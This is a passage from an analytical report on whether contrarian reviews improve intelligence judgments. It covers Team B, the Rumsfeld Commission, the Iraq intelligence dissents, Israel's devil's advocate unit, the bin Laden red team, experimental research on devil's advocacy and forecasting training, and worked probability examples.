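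The committee expressly declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. This was understandable in 1978, when most of the forecasts were for years still to come, but it meant the committee could praise the technical teams only for how they had worked. Later evidence lets us check one of those teams, the accuracy panel, and the result is uncomfortable.

Accuracy mattered because the United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in hardened silos, which only a near hit could destroy. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. If the misses scatter in a bell curve around the target, the chance of landing within a distance r is

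1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Suppose a warhead has to land within 300 metres of a silo to destroy it. If half of warheads land within 250 metres of their target (a CEP of 250 metres), two independent warheads have an 86% chance of destroying the silo, and about 140 of the 1,000 silos would survive. With a CEP of 390 metres, the chance drops to 56% and about 440 would survive. A modest error in estimating accuracy can therefore greatly distort an estimate of the danger of a surprise attack.

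Podvig compares the American figures with those in Kataev's papers:

| Soviet missiles | American estimate before Team B | American estimate afterwards | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missiles with several independently aimed warheads, deployed from 1974 | 470 m at best | about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Upgraded versions, tested from 1977 | 280 m, expected in the early 1980s | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

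Government estimates had already overstated the accuracy of the Soviet missiles of 1974 by roughly 200 metres. Team B argued that the missiles were even more accurate. The government analysts resisted at first, but their estimates after 1976 generally used a figure of about 400 metres, which increased the error to between 250 and 300 metres. The Senate committee found this exchange the most rewarding, but it seems to have made the estimate worse.

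Garthoff disputes Team B's influence on the accuracy estimates. He attributes the overestimates of the late 1970s to Soviet flight tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which went better than American analysts had expected. The two accounts are partly about different missiles. Those tests involved the upgraded versions, so they explain the second row of the table better than the first. Podvig considers the change from 470 to 400 metres minor until the upgraded missiles arrived and analysts mistook them for a new generation not expected before the 1980s. Team B therefore probably deserves some of the blame for the first error but little for the second, which alarmed Washington more.

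Assessments of the accuracy panel also depend on when they were made. Garthoff, drawing on a 1989 CIA review, wrote that estimates in the early 1970s had tended to understate the accuracy of Soviet missiles. If so, the panel had pushed the estimates in the right direction. Kataev's papers indicate the opposite, at least for missiles deployed from 1974, but they became available only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Someone assessing the panel in 1989 might well have concluded that it had improved the estimates.

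### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders had a real grievance against the official estimators, whose forecasts had been too low for much of the 1960s. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that for years the estimators confined dissenting views to "little footnotes". The Senate committee itself found their treatment of Soviet aims too brief to be useful. Pipes argued in a 1977 essay that Americans formed their nuclear doctrine largely without considering Soviet doctrine, and that the Soviet military usually meant what it said. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, quotes the essay in Arms Control Wonk's *Team B* (2012) and replies that this took doctrine too literally. Generals write plans for winning nuclear wars, but political leaders have to approve them, and in every crisis so far leaders have gone to great lengths to avoid doing so.

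Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members. He wrote that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. He compared the group to an imaginary Team B in 1962 made up of analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the false belief that the Soviets were rapidly pulling ahead in missiles.

The comparison weakens his argument. In 1962 the estimators had already cut their inflated numbers drastically, and they were about to spend several years forecasting too few missiles. A panel of doubters would probably have pushed their numbers lower still. By 1976 the estimators had stopped undercounting launchers, and according to Garthoff their forecasts of Soviet warheads from 1970 to 1977 tended to be somewhat high. Both panels would have been correcting the previous decade's mistake, and past errors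 are a poor guide to whether the current draft is too high or too low.

Wallop made the better argument that it was illogical to assess the quality of two estimates without asking which was true, since an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy. Moynihan likewise proposed judging each line of argument by how well it had predicted and explained events. They were right about the test, and both expected Team B to pass it, but Team B failed it on the Backfire bomber, submarines and the growth of Soviet spending.

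### How far the official estimate moved

In the December 1976 estimate, the CIA's drafters wrote that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States if war came. They did not say whether the Soviets could realistically hope to achieve this. The military services dissented, arguing that Soviet leaders thought they could become able to wage a nuclear war and dominate the world afterward. The State Department dissented in the other direction, denying that this was a practical Soviet objective. The services had registered milder versions of their view in 1974 and 1975, before Team B existed.

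Garthoff concludes that Team B had little direct effect, though it encouraged the more alarmed military analysts and made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more cautious and equivocal. Podvig thinks it had more influence, citing the next year's estimate, which attributed to the Soviets the goal of being able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Opinion in Washington may have moved further than the estimates did. In early 1978, Moynihan observed that the view that the Soviets intended to overtake the United States had gone "from heresy to respectability" within about a year. But by March 1980 the CIA's text again described approximate parity and mutual deterrence.

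Garthoff reports that in every year from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest official American forecast of Soviet warheads exceeded the number the Soviets deployed. In 1981 and 1982 the estimators predicted that the Soviets would have about 10,000 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles by 1988, but Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500. The estimators also overestimated several-fold how much blast pressure many Soviet silos could withstand. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely gained the ability to destroy American silos that the estimators thought it had a decade earlier. They corrected their figures for Soviet missile accuracy only in the mid-1980s, after the United States had begun a large programme of new missiles partly in response to the supposed danger.

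Krepon calls Team B the pivot from estimates that were too low to estimates that were too high. The timing fits, but it does not prove that Team B caused the change. The estimators had swung from too high to too low in the early 1960s without any outside panel, and they may have overcorrected again on their own. Even without Team B, analysts had a reason to estimate high because, as Krepon mentions, overstating an enemy's nuclear forces is usually safer for an analyst's career than understating them.

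### What one case can settle

Team B's members and its question leaned the same way. The team had very little time, its members outranked their opponents, and somebody leaked the results. Because these defects occurred together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the overstatement. The Senate committee's remedy, balanced membership and closer supervision, is sensible, but the episode did not test it, because no balanced panel on Soviet objectives ever examined the same evidence. Garthoff afterwards wished for a more imaginative "Team C". Later contrarian reviews in intelligence provide some of the missing comparisons.

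Able critics do not always improve a judgment, even when they have all the evidence and a chance to argue, as the objectives panel did. The accuracy panel also had a better exchange than the objectives panel, but its arguments still seem to have made the estimate worse.

The two teams' forecasts are also harder to score than they needed to be, because both sides argued mainly in adjectives. The forecast of "perhaps 500" Backfires was one of the few precise enough to check, and it gave no probability. If Bush had made both teams state the probability that the Soviets would have more than 350 Backfires by the start of 1984, they could have written down their answers in a few minutes, and within eight years everyone would have known whose estimate deserved more trust.

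## When did other contrarian reviews in intelligence help, mislead or go unheard?

Later challenges to intelligence judgments avoided some of Team B's faults. In 1998 a commission on missile threats had a neutral question, and both parties nominated its members. In 2002 two American departments dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme, while the Pentagon promoted its own view of Iraq's links with al-Qaeda. Israel has kept a permanent devil's advocate unit since the 1973 war. In 2011 a red team checked the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Pakistan.

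### The Rumsfeld Commission

In November 1995 American intelligence agencies forecast that no country other than the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states in the next 15 years. In *What we did*, the physicist Garwin (1998) recalls that some members of Congress were dissatisfied, often because the estimate gave them no reason to build a national missile defence at once. A panel under Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence, reviewed the estimate and, according to PBS, found "no breach of the integrity of the intelligence process". A second panel, which Congress created by law and Donald Rumsfeld chaired, was much more alarmed.

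This second panel had a better design than Team B. Congress asked it to assess the "nature and magnitude" of the missile threat, which allowed an answer in either direction. Republican leaders nominated six of the nine members, including Paul Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B. Democratic leaders nominated the other three, including Garwin, who opposed the missile defence system then under development. The intelligence agencies supplied documents and hundreds of briefings over six months. Members could add footnotes to the report, preferably backed by at least two of them, but nobody did. Garwin thought Rumsfeld had run the group fairly.

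The Rumsfeld Commission's public summary, *Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, opens with its main warning. All nine members agreed that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision" to acquire the capability. Iraq would need ten years. They added that the United States might not know about such a decision for several of those years.

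In August 1998, six weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket. It failed to put its small satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American intelligence and made the commission look prescient. Five years later, however, Thielmann's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* (2003) found that none of the countries had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one. North Korea's larger Taepo Dong-2 failed within a minute on its first flight in 2006, and the country did not test an intercontinental missile until July 2017, 19 years after the report. By then Iran had put small satellites into orbit but had not tested such a missile. The American invasion of 2003 cut short the ten years the commission had given Iraq. The 1995 forecast that the commission had set out to correct held for its full 15 years.

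### Why the five-year warning is hard to score

The commission's warning was conditional. It estimated how long a country would need after deciding to build a missile, but gave no probability that any country would decide. Suppose two readers agree that a country has an 80% chance of succeeding within five years of a decision. One is 80% sure that North Korea has already decided, and the other is only 10% sure. Their probabilities of a missile by 2003 are

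0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

Both can quote the commission in support, although one expects the missile and the other does not.

The same gap protects the warning from the evidence. Imagine an analyst in 1998 who gives even odds that North Korea has decided. The analyst also gives even odds to a "fast" theory, in which a country that decides has an 80% chance of success within five years, and a "slow" theory, in which it has a 20% chance. No missile appears by 2003. The fast theory gave that result a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the slow theory gave it 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9. The probability of the fast theory is now

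0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%

The absence of a missile therefore lowers the probability only from 50% to 40%, because North Korea may never have decided to build one. Knowing the date of the decision would help a great deal, but the commission had warned that the decision might stay secret.

Garwin relies on this distinction. He writes that the Rumsfeld Commission's members judged only what the countries had the capacity to do, and that the differences from the 1995 estimate were "more apparent than real". If so, the commission hardly contradicted the estimate it was known for discrediting. But the commission also wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles to threaten American territory. Thielmann reasonably argues that this gave readers the impression that the five years had already begun. Read that way, the forecast was about 14 years too early for North Korea.

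The members rightly saw that new missile powers could buy or borrow much of the technology, and that they might deploy missiles after very little testing, as North Korea had done with a shorter-range missile it had apparently tested only once. A government also has a legitimate use for a conditional estimate, since it needs to know how much time it would have if it detected a decision. And North Korea suspended long-range flight tests in 1999, so diplomacy may have postponed some of what the commission feared. But the members could still have included the probability of a decision, which they left out. Each of the nine could have written down the chance that North Korea would test an intercontinental missile by July 2003.

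The method made it easy to leave out likelihood. Garwin explains that the members asked what a country would need for a long-range missile programme in the 1990s, and then which facts supported or contradicted the existence of one. That is a sensible way to find out what is possible, and a group with varied politics can agree on that without agreeing on what is likely. This may be why nobody wanted a dissenting footnote.

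Advocates of missile defence immediately used the report to argue for building one. According to Thielmann, the intelligence agencies also changed their next full estimate, in 1999. They began counting a missile as a threat from its first flight test instead of waiting until it was ready for military use, and they gave more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was likely. They also expected the Taepo Dong-2 to fly that year, but it first flew seven years later. Thielmann was a party to the dispute, having worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, the only agency to dissent publicly from the new line, but the missile tests support him on the timing. He also gives the report and the North Korean launch much of the credit for the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences.

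### The Pentagon's alternative view of Iraq and al-Qaeda

By 2002 Rumsfeld was secretary of defence and Wolfowitz was his deputy. Staff in the Pentagon's policy office, under Douglas Feith, went through the agencies' intelligence reports looking for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda and presented the results to senior officials, including some at the White House. Like Team B, they looked for a threat that the official analysts might have understated, but they had no formal terms of reference and did not have to defend their conclusions in a debate.

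One of their claims concerned a reported meeting in Prague in April 2001 between Mohammed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2007, Senator Carl Levin, a long-standing critic of Feith, said that the office had called the meeting "key" evidence of Iraqi involvement in the attacks. The intelligence agencies doubted that the meeting had happened and had told senior officials so. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the available evidence did not support the report of the meeting, and it found no evidence that contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda had developed into a working relationship.

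The Defense Department's inspector general reported on Feith's office in February 2007. He found that it had "developed, produced and then disseminated alternative intelligence assessments", according to a statement by Levin that the Federation of American Scientists reproduced. Some of the assessments' conclusions contradicted the consensus of the intelligence agencies. The inspector general called the activity "inappropriate" but did not find it unlawful. The department's own news story, *IG Report* (2007), led with the conclusion that the work was legal and authorised.

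Feith told Fox News that it was "bizarre" to call authorised work inappropriate. His former office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, had already sent the inspector general a long rebuttal, *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), which begins with a list of alleged errors. The defence has some force, because policy officials must be free to question intelligence and a rule against contradicting the consensus would forbid every contrarian review.

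The inspector general complained more narrowly that the assessments did not clearly show where they departed from the consensus. He also found that the White House briefing included a slide criticising the agencies' methods, which the presenters had left out when they briefed George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. Tenet therefore could not answer the criticism, and the White House officials heard no reply. Anyone judging whether a challenge is sound needs to hear how the people who made the original judgment respond to it.

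### The dissents on Iraq's nuclear programme

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war, the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium.

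The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the overall judgment. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons but didn't think the evidence was enough to show that he had restarted a coherent programme. In this report's terms, the bureau challenged the majority's confidence without giving a likelihood of its own. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, but it agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

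These objections appeared in three places in the estimate. The State Department's main dissent was in a box accompanying the key judgments at the front, and Energy's view of the tubes was in a parenthesis in the same section. The State Department also called reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this objection ended up in a box about the tubes near the back. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in its 2004 report on the prewar intelligence that about 60 pages separated this objection from the passage on uranium.

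The agencies removed the names of the dissenting departments from the public version. They wrote that most specialists thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, while "some" believed they were probably for conventional weapons. Members of the public could not tell from this that the sceptics included the government's centrifuge experts. In July 2003 a senior official told reporters that President Bush and his national security adviser had not read all of the classified version, and did not read footnotes in a 90-page document. Bush had repeated the story about African uranium in his State of the Union address that January, attributing it to the British government.

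After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The State Department had been right to doubt the majority. The Energy Department had been right about the tubes but wrong to think Iraq was restarting the programme. Like the majority, the State Department's analysts also mistakenly believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so a president who trusted the dissenters on everything would still have been wrong about those weapons.

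In 2002, Feith's staff presented a poor case in person to people close to the president, while the State Department's good case appeared in a box in a long document. Dissents from an assessment may easily go unheard in the same way if the panel only publishes them. The panel could require the lead authors to answer each dissent beside the judgment it disputes, and to include both the dissent and the answer in any summary.

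### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel's military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments after the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. Israelis know the unit by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra*, roughly "the opposite may be true". It can review any intelligence assessment and its staff work inside the organisation, so it has had neither Team B's twelve-week deadline nor a sponsor with a particular conclusion in mind.

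The unit has been right before. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, it argued from intelligence reports that Hezbollah had Iranian missiles that could hit ships, but naval intelligence denied it. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, a blog at Leiden University, a missile then struck an Israeli ship off the coast and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's defences. The blog lists this among the cases in which the devil's advocate made an impact, but the warning seems to have had little effect.

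A television report, summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, made public the warnings the unit gave before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The unit's head wrote two notes, on 21 and 26 September, disputing the assumption that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, and military and political decision-makers received both. He made the same case at an annual intelligence conference on 26 September and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

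This account relies on a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December, two months after the attack. It also conflicts with *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures"), in which the Israeli intelligence historian Bar-Joseph writes that, as far as anyone knows, no one of middle or senior rank challenged the belief that Israel had deterred Hamas. He may not have counted the unit or may not have accepted the letter as evidence. Publishing the September notes would settle most of the question.

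Even if the letter is accurate, the warning was vague. The officer predicted a "confrontation", and Israel and Hamas had fought several since 2008, mostly with rockets and air strikes. The reported summary gives no date or probability and doesn't mention thousands of fighters crossing the border. The Jerusalem Post reported that the army's later inquiries identified the main failure as not considering that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. A commander who fully accepted the warning might still have prepared only for another exchange of rockets.

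More specific warnings came from lower ranks. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for a large invasion, and about two months before the attack an intelligence officer in the Gaza Division noticed that Hamas's training resembled the plan. Bar-Joseph reports that the division's chief intelligence officer dismissed the scenario as not serious and did not show it to the chief of staff when he visited a month before the attack. Soldiers watching the border reported unusual activity, and a sergeant in signals intelligence warned that Hamas was practising the plan.

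In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, Hanauer and Connell (2024) blame leaders who would not listen. The devil's advocate unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, which they consider too few for the number of threats Israel faces, but they doubt that more staff would have persuaded anyone. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, made the first known request by a senior commander for a sceptical look at the intelligence on Gaza. He did so after an aide woke him at 3:30 on the morning of the attack, three hours before Hamas struck.

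A permanent devil's advocate also has a problem that better listeners would not solve. Suppose 5% of the army's assessments are seriously wrong. If the unit attacks every assessment, its attack on a particular one carries no information, and the chance that it is wrong stays at 5%. If the unit attacks 80% of the wrong assessments and 40% of the sound ones, an attack raises that chance to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 10%

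If it attacked only 4% of the sound ones, the same attack would raise the chance to about 51%. So commanders act rationally when they partly discount a unit whose job is to object. They would need to know how often it had objected and how often it had been right, but that record is not public.

The unit's own veterans judge it by whether it encourages competition between interpretations, even if its own view proves wrong. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a 2024 review from an Israeli research institute, describes a book on the unit in which three writers with access to internal documents reach this conclusion. It is a fair description of what a devil's advocate can offer, since a good objection may force analysts to improve a conclusion that was already right. But somebody should check whether the analysts' assessments do improve. The writers also complain that analysts often state their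 judgments too vaguely for anyone to challenge properly. Both the unit and an outside scorekeeper need claims precise enough to be proved wrong.

### The house in Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, the CIA believed bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It had followed a courier there, but nobody had photographed bin Laden at the compound or heard his voice. President Obama had to decide whether to send soldiers into Pakistan without its government's consent.

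The journalist Mark Bowden reports the estimates that officials gave Obama in *The Finish* (2012). The leader of the CIA team was 95% sure. Most of the others were at about 80%, Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, was at 60%, and some were as low as 30% or 40%. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, set up a red team of analysts from outside the group that had built the case. They had the evidence but very little time. Their lowest estimate was about 40%. Leiter told Obama that even this was far better than anything the government had had in ten years.

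Obama found the range of numbers unhelpful and said that the odds were about fifty-fifty. He ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was there. That result favours the 95% estimate over the 40% one by about 2.4 to 1 (0.95 to 0.40), which is weak evidence about who was better calibrated. Morell reportedly told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons in 2002 had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence. The Iraq case turned out to be wrong, so 95% may have been too high for evidence of that quality.

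Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser used the episode in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) to argue that the officials had mixed up likelihood and confidence. Their first point is that a decision-maker who has to act now can replace a range of probabilities with a single number. If a successful raid is worth V and a raid on the wrong house costs C, the expected value of going in is

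pV − (1 − p)C

Here p is the probability that bin Laden is inside. The formula is linear in p, so if you are unsure whether p is 40% or 95%, you can use the average of the two, weighted by how credible each is, and get the same answer. Giving equal weight to estimates of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%, for example, produces 69%. Obama's fifty-fifty was lower than every estimate except the 40%. If he meant it literally, he was discarding much of what his advisers had told him, but he may only have meant that he could not be sure.

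Friedman and Zeckhauser give confidence a separate job, which is to tell the decision-maker how much the estimate might move if more information came in. Suppose the estimate is 60%, and a drone could take a photograph next week that would give the right answer nine times in ten. A positive result would raise the probability to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

and a negative one would lower it to about 14%. That might well be worth a week's delay. If no further evidence is obtainable, the estimate is still 60% but waiting achieves nothing, and in 2011 it also risked a leak. The likelihood is identical in both situations, so a president who hears only "60%" cannot tell them apart.

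Morell told Obama that the officials had the same information but gave different probabilities that bin Laden was in the compound because their experiences differed. Those who had spent years successfully hunting al-Qaeda were sure of themselves, and those who had lived through the mistake about Iraq's weapons were wary. A wary analyst may lower the probability to signal that the evidence is thin, but the reader will take it to mean that bin Laden is probably somewhere else.

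Using a single number is also difficult, because somebody has to choose how to weight the estimates. Averaging cannot remove a shared error, such as the one most analysts made over Iraq. But Friedman and Zeckhauser are right about the immediate decision. As Leiter's remark about 40% suggests, nobody has to settle the dispute first if even the most sceptical estimate is high enough to justify acting. The red team's most useful contribution may have been to show that Obama's choice did not depend on whose estimate was right.

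### What famous cases leave out

A success rate calculated from these cases would be unreliable, because historians and journalists remember reviews that were followed by a disaster or started a political fight. They have little reason to write about a review when a red team quietly corrects a draft and nothing goes wrong, or when it warns of an attack that never comes.

Judging contrarian reviews by their famous cases can be misleading. Suppose a unit writes 100 warnings and five are right. Two of those five precede a catastrophe and become famous. The public then knows of only two warnings, both correct and both ignored, and concludes that commanders should always listen. Commanders who always listened would have prepared for 95 events that didn't happen. Selection can also work against contrarians, since more historians will study a red team that inflates a threat and helps to change a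 treaty than one that modestly lowers an estimate.

The cases are more useful for showing how a review can go wrong even when some parts of its design are sound:

| Case | Who asked, and for what | Evidence available | What the challengers argued | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Congress; assess the missile threat | Full access | North Korea and Iran about five years from a missile after a decision, Iraq ten | North Korea's first intercontinental test came in 2017; Iran had held none by then | Agencies adopted a more alarmed tone; missile defence gained support |
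| Pentagon policy office, 2002 | Pentagon leaders; no formal terms | Agencies' reports | Iraq had significant links with al-Qaeda | 9/11 Commission found no working relationship | White House officials heard it without a reply from the agencies |
| State and Energy dissents, 2002 | Agencies' standing right to dissent | Same as the majority | State: too little evidence of a nuclear programme; Energy: tubes probably not for centrifuges | State was right to doubt; Energy was right about the tubes only | Little effect |
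| Israeli devil's advocate unit, 2023 | Military intelligence; challenge any assessment | Internal access, very few staff | Hamas would soon start a confrontation | Mass invasion on 7 October | No known change of policy |
| Bin Laden red team, 2011 | Counterterrorism chief; recheck the CIA's case | CIA evidence, little time | As low as 40% that bin Laden was there | He was there | Obama called it fifty-fifty and ordered the raid |

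## Does organised dissent improve judgment when it is tested?

Experiments avoid the main problem with famous cases because researchers decide in advance which groups will face dissent and count every group, including those where nothing memorable happened.

Studies of organised dissent don't all measure the same thing. Dissent might help people raise more ideas, reach a better decision, or state better-calibrated probabilities. Most experiments on devil's advocates measured ideas or decisions. The best evidence on probabilities comes from forecasting research in which nobody was assigned to dissent.

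### Devil's advocates in decision groups

In the 1970s and 1980s, management researchers compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also argues for a rival plan. Richard Cosier and his colleagues tested both by asking laboratory participants to predict companies' price-to-earnings ratios from a few financial figures. Dialectical inquiry did no better than devil's advocacy or an expert recommendation alone, and sometimes did worse.

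Charles Schwenk pooled the research on both methods in a 1990 meta-analysis. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. This is probably the best evidence for the role, but the comparison favoured the devil's advocate, because the other participants had often heard only an expert's recommendation. Outside experts will have criticised an AI panel's draft before a devil's advocate sees it, so the advocate would have less to add.

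The price-to-earnings task at least had right answers. But participants gave a single figure without a probability, so the results can't show whether hearing an advocate increased or reduced their overconfidence.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested middle managers instead of students. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that sought consensus. However, De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of teams and found that those with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse, although earlier writers had expected a little conflict to help. This is a correlation, so poor performance may have caused some of the disagreement.

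### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate may not believe the argument they are making, and everyone else in the group knows this. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected that this undermines the benefit of dissent. Nemeth describes two experiments on the question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article for the magazine Spirituality & Health.

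In the first study, four people sat at a table behind partitions and believed they were discussing a personal injury case by computer, but the researchers had scripted every message they received. Every participant favoured low compensation, under $150,000, and two of the supposed colleagues agreed. In some groups, the third colleague argued for a much larger sum. The arguments were the same each time, but some participants believed they were the colleague's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the colleague to play devil's advocate.

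Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position. Nemeth interprets this as the second group convincing themselves they had been right.

The second experiment is Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice of the researchers typing the dissent from a script. In the three devil's advocate versions, the others knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned argument, knew that the advocate agreed with it, or didn't know either way. Only sincere, unassigned dissent led participants to propose more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate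 did not have this effect in any version, even when the others knew that the advocate agreed with the argument.

Neither experiment measured accuracy. There is no correct award for pain and suffering, and a long list of creative solutions may not contain a good one. But if a devil's advocate on an AI panel had the same effect, the members would become more confident in their first estimate without learning anything about the risk.

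In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied groups that were more like real working groups. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members already preferred the same option, and in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then observed whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported their favourite. Real disagreement prevented this better than devil's advocacy did. Confidence seems to explain much of the difference, presumably because people who feel sure see little point in looking for contrary evidence.

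Sincere dissent can also lead to better decisions when the relevant facts are scattered. Suppose everyone on a hiring committee knows the same two good things about one candidate, while each member knows a different good thing about another. The second candidate may be the better choice, but nobody can see this until the members pool what they know. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 groups of three a problem like this with four candidates. Groups that began unanimously in favour of a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began divided found the right one more often, even if none of their members had initially favoured that candidate, because the dissenters kept the discussion going. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus in 1985 found no benefit from disagreement on such a task, so the effect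 is not guaranteed.

A panel cannot order anyone to be sincere, but it can recruit reviewers who already disagree with the draft. Team B was recruited this way, and its members overstated the Soviet threat even though they sincerely believed what they argued. The experiments explain why sincere opponents make other people think harder, but they give no reason to expect that the opponents are right, or that a group made up only of them will examine its own views. In the divided groups that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied, people with different preferences had to reach a decision together. To reproduce those conditions, a panel would need sincere critics who think its estimate is too low and others who think it is too high.

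### Techniques for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies also teach analysts to challenge their own conclusions. The best-known method is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks which items are inconsistent with which explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks highest. The method is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for an explanation they already favour.

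The method can go wrong when some explanations were much more likely than others to begin with. Suppose that 5% of the shipping containers entering a port hold smuggled goods. Late paperwork accompanies 80% of the containers with smuggled goods and 20% of the honest ones. If the paperwork for one container is late, an ACH table contains one item that fits smuggling well and honesty badly, so smuggling comes out ahead. But the probability of smuggling is only

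(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

The table has no place for the 5%. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem with this feature. The analysts who used ACH were less likely to take account of the starting probabilities. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, used the same experiment and found that these analysts were also marginally less accurate and that their probabilities were less coherent. For example, the chances they gave to a complete set of explanations were less likely to add up to 100%.

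Real evidence is messier than the figures in that experiment, and analysts often have to judge whether a source is reliable. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested whether ACH does better under those conditions. Among its 227 participants, the ACH group again showed no advantage over people who used no technique.

By then, ACH had been standard advice for years. Dhami and colleagues note that it appeared in an American government primer in 2009 and a British defence handbook in 2013, although hardly anyone had tested it. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, found that American agencies were increasingly using such techniques without systematically evaluating them. In its small pilot study, intelligence publications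 that used the techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than those that did not. This helps readers who want to know what might happen, but, as with the Rumsfeld Commission's report, a wider list of possibilities can come with less accurate probabilities. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that already called for broad treatment.

### What made forecasters more accurate

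Between 2011 and 2013 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament that scored probabilities. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments by the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers, mostly American men with postgraduate education, made forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

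The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and to receive training or not. The training took about 45 minutes. In its most effective version, volunteers learned to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. The table gives average second-year scores for forecasts made in the middle weeks of a question. The scores use Brier's original scale, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

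| Forecasters | Average Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.32 |
| In teams, trained | 0.28 |
| Teams of the previous year's best forecasters | 0.19 |

Training and teamwork together reduced the score by more than a quarter. Both also improved calibration, though teamwork did so only in the second year. Four years of tournaments confirmed the effect of training. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

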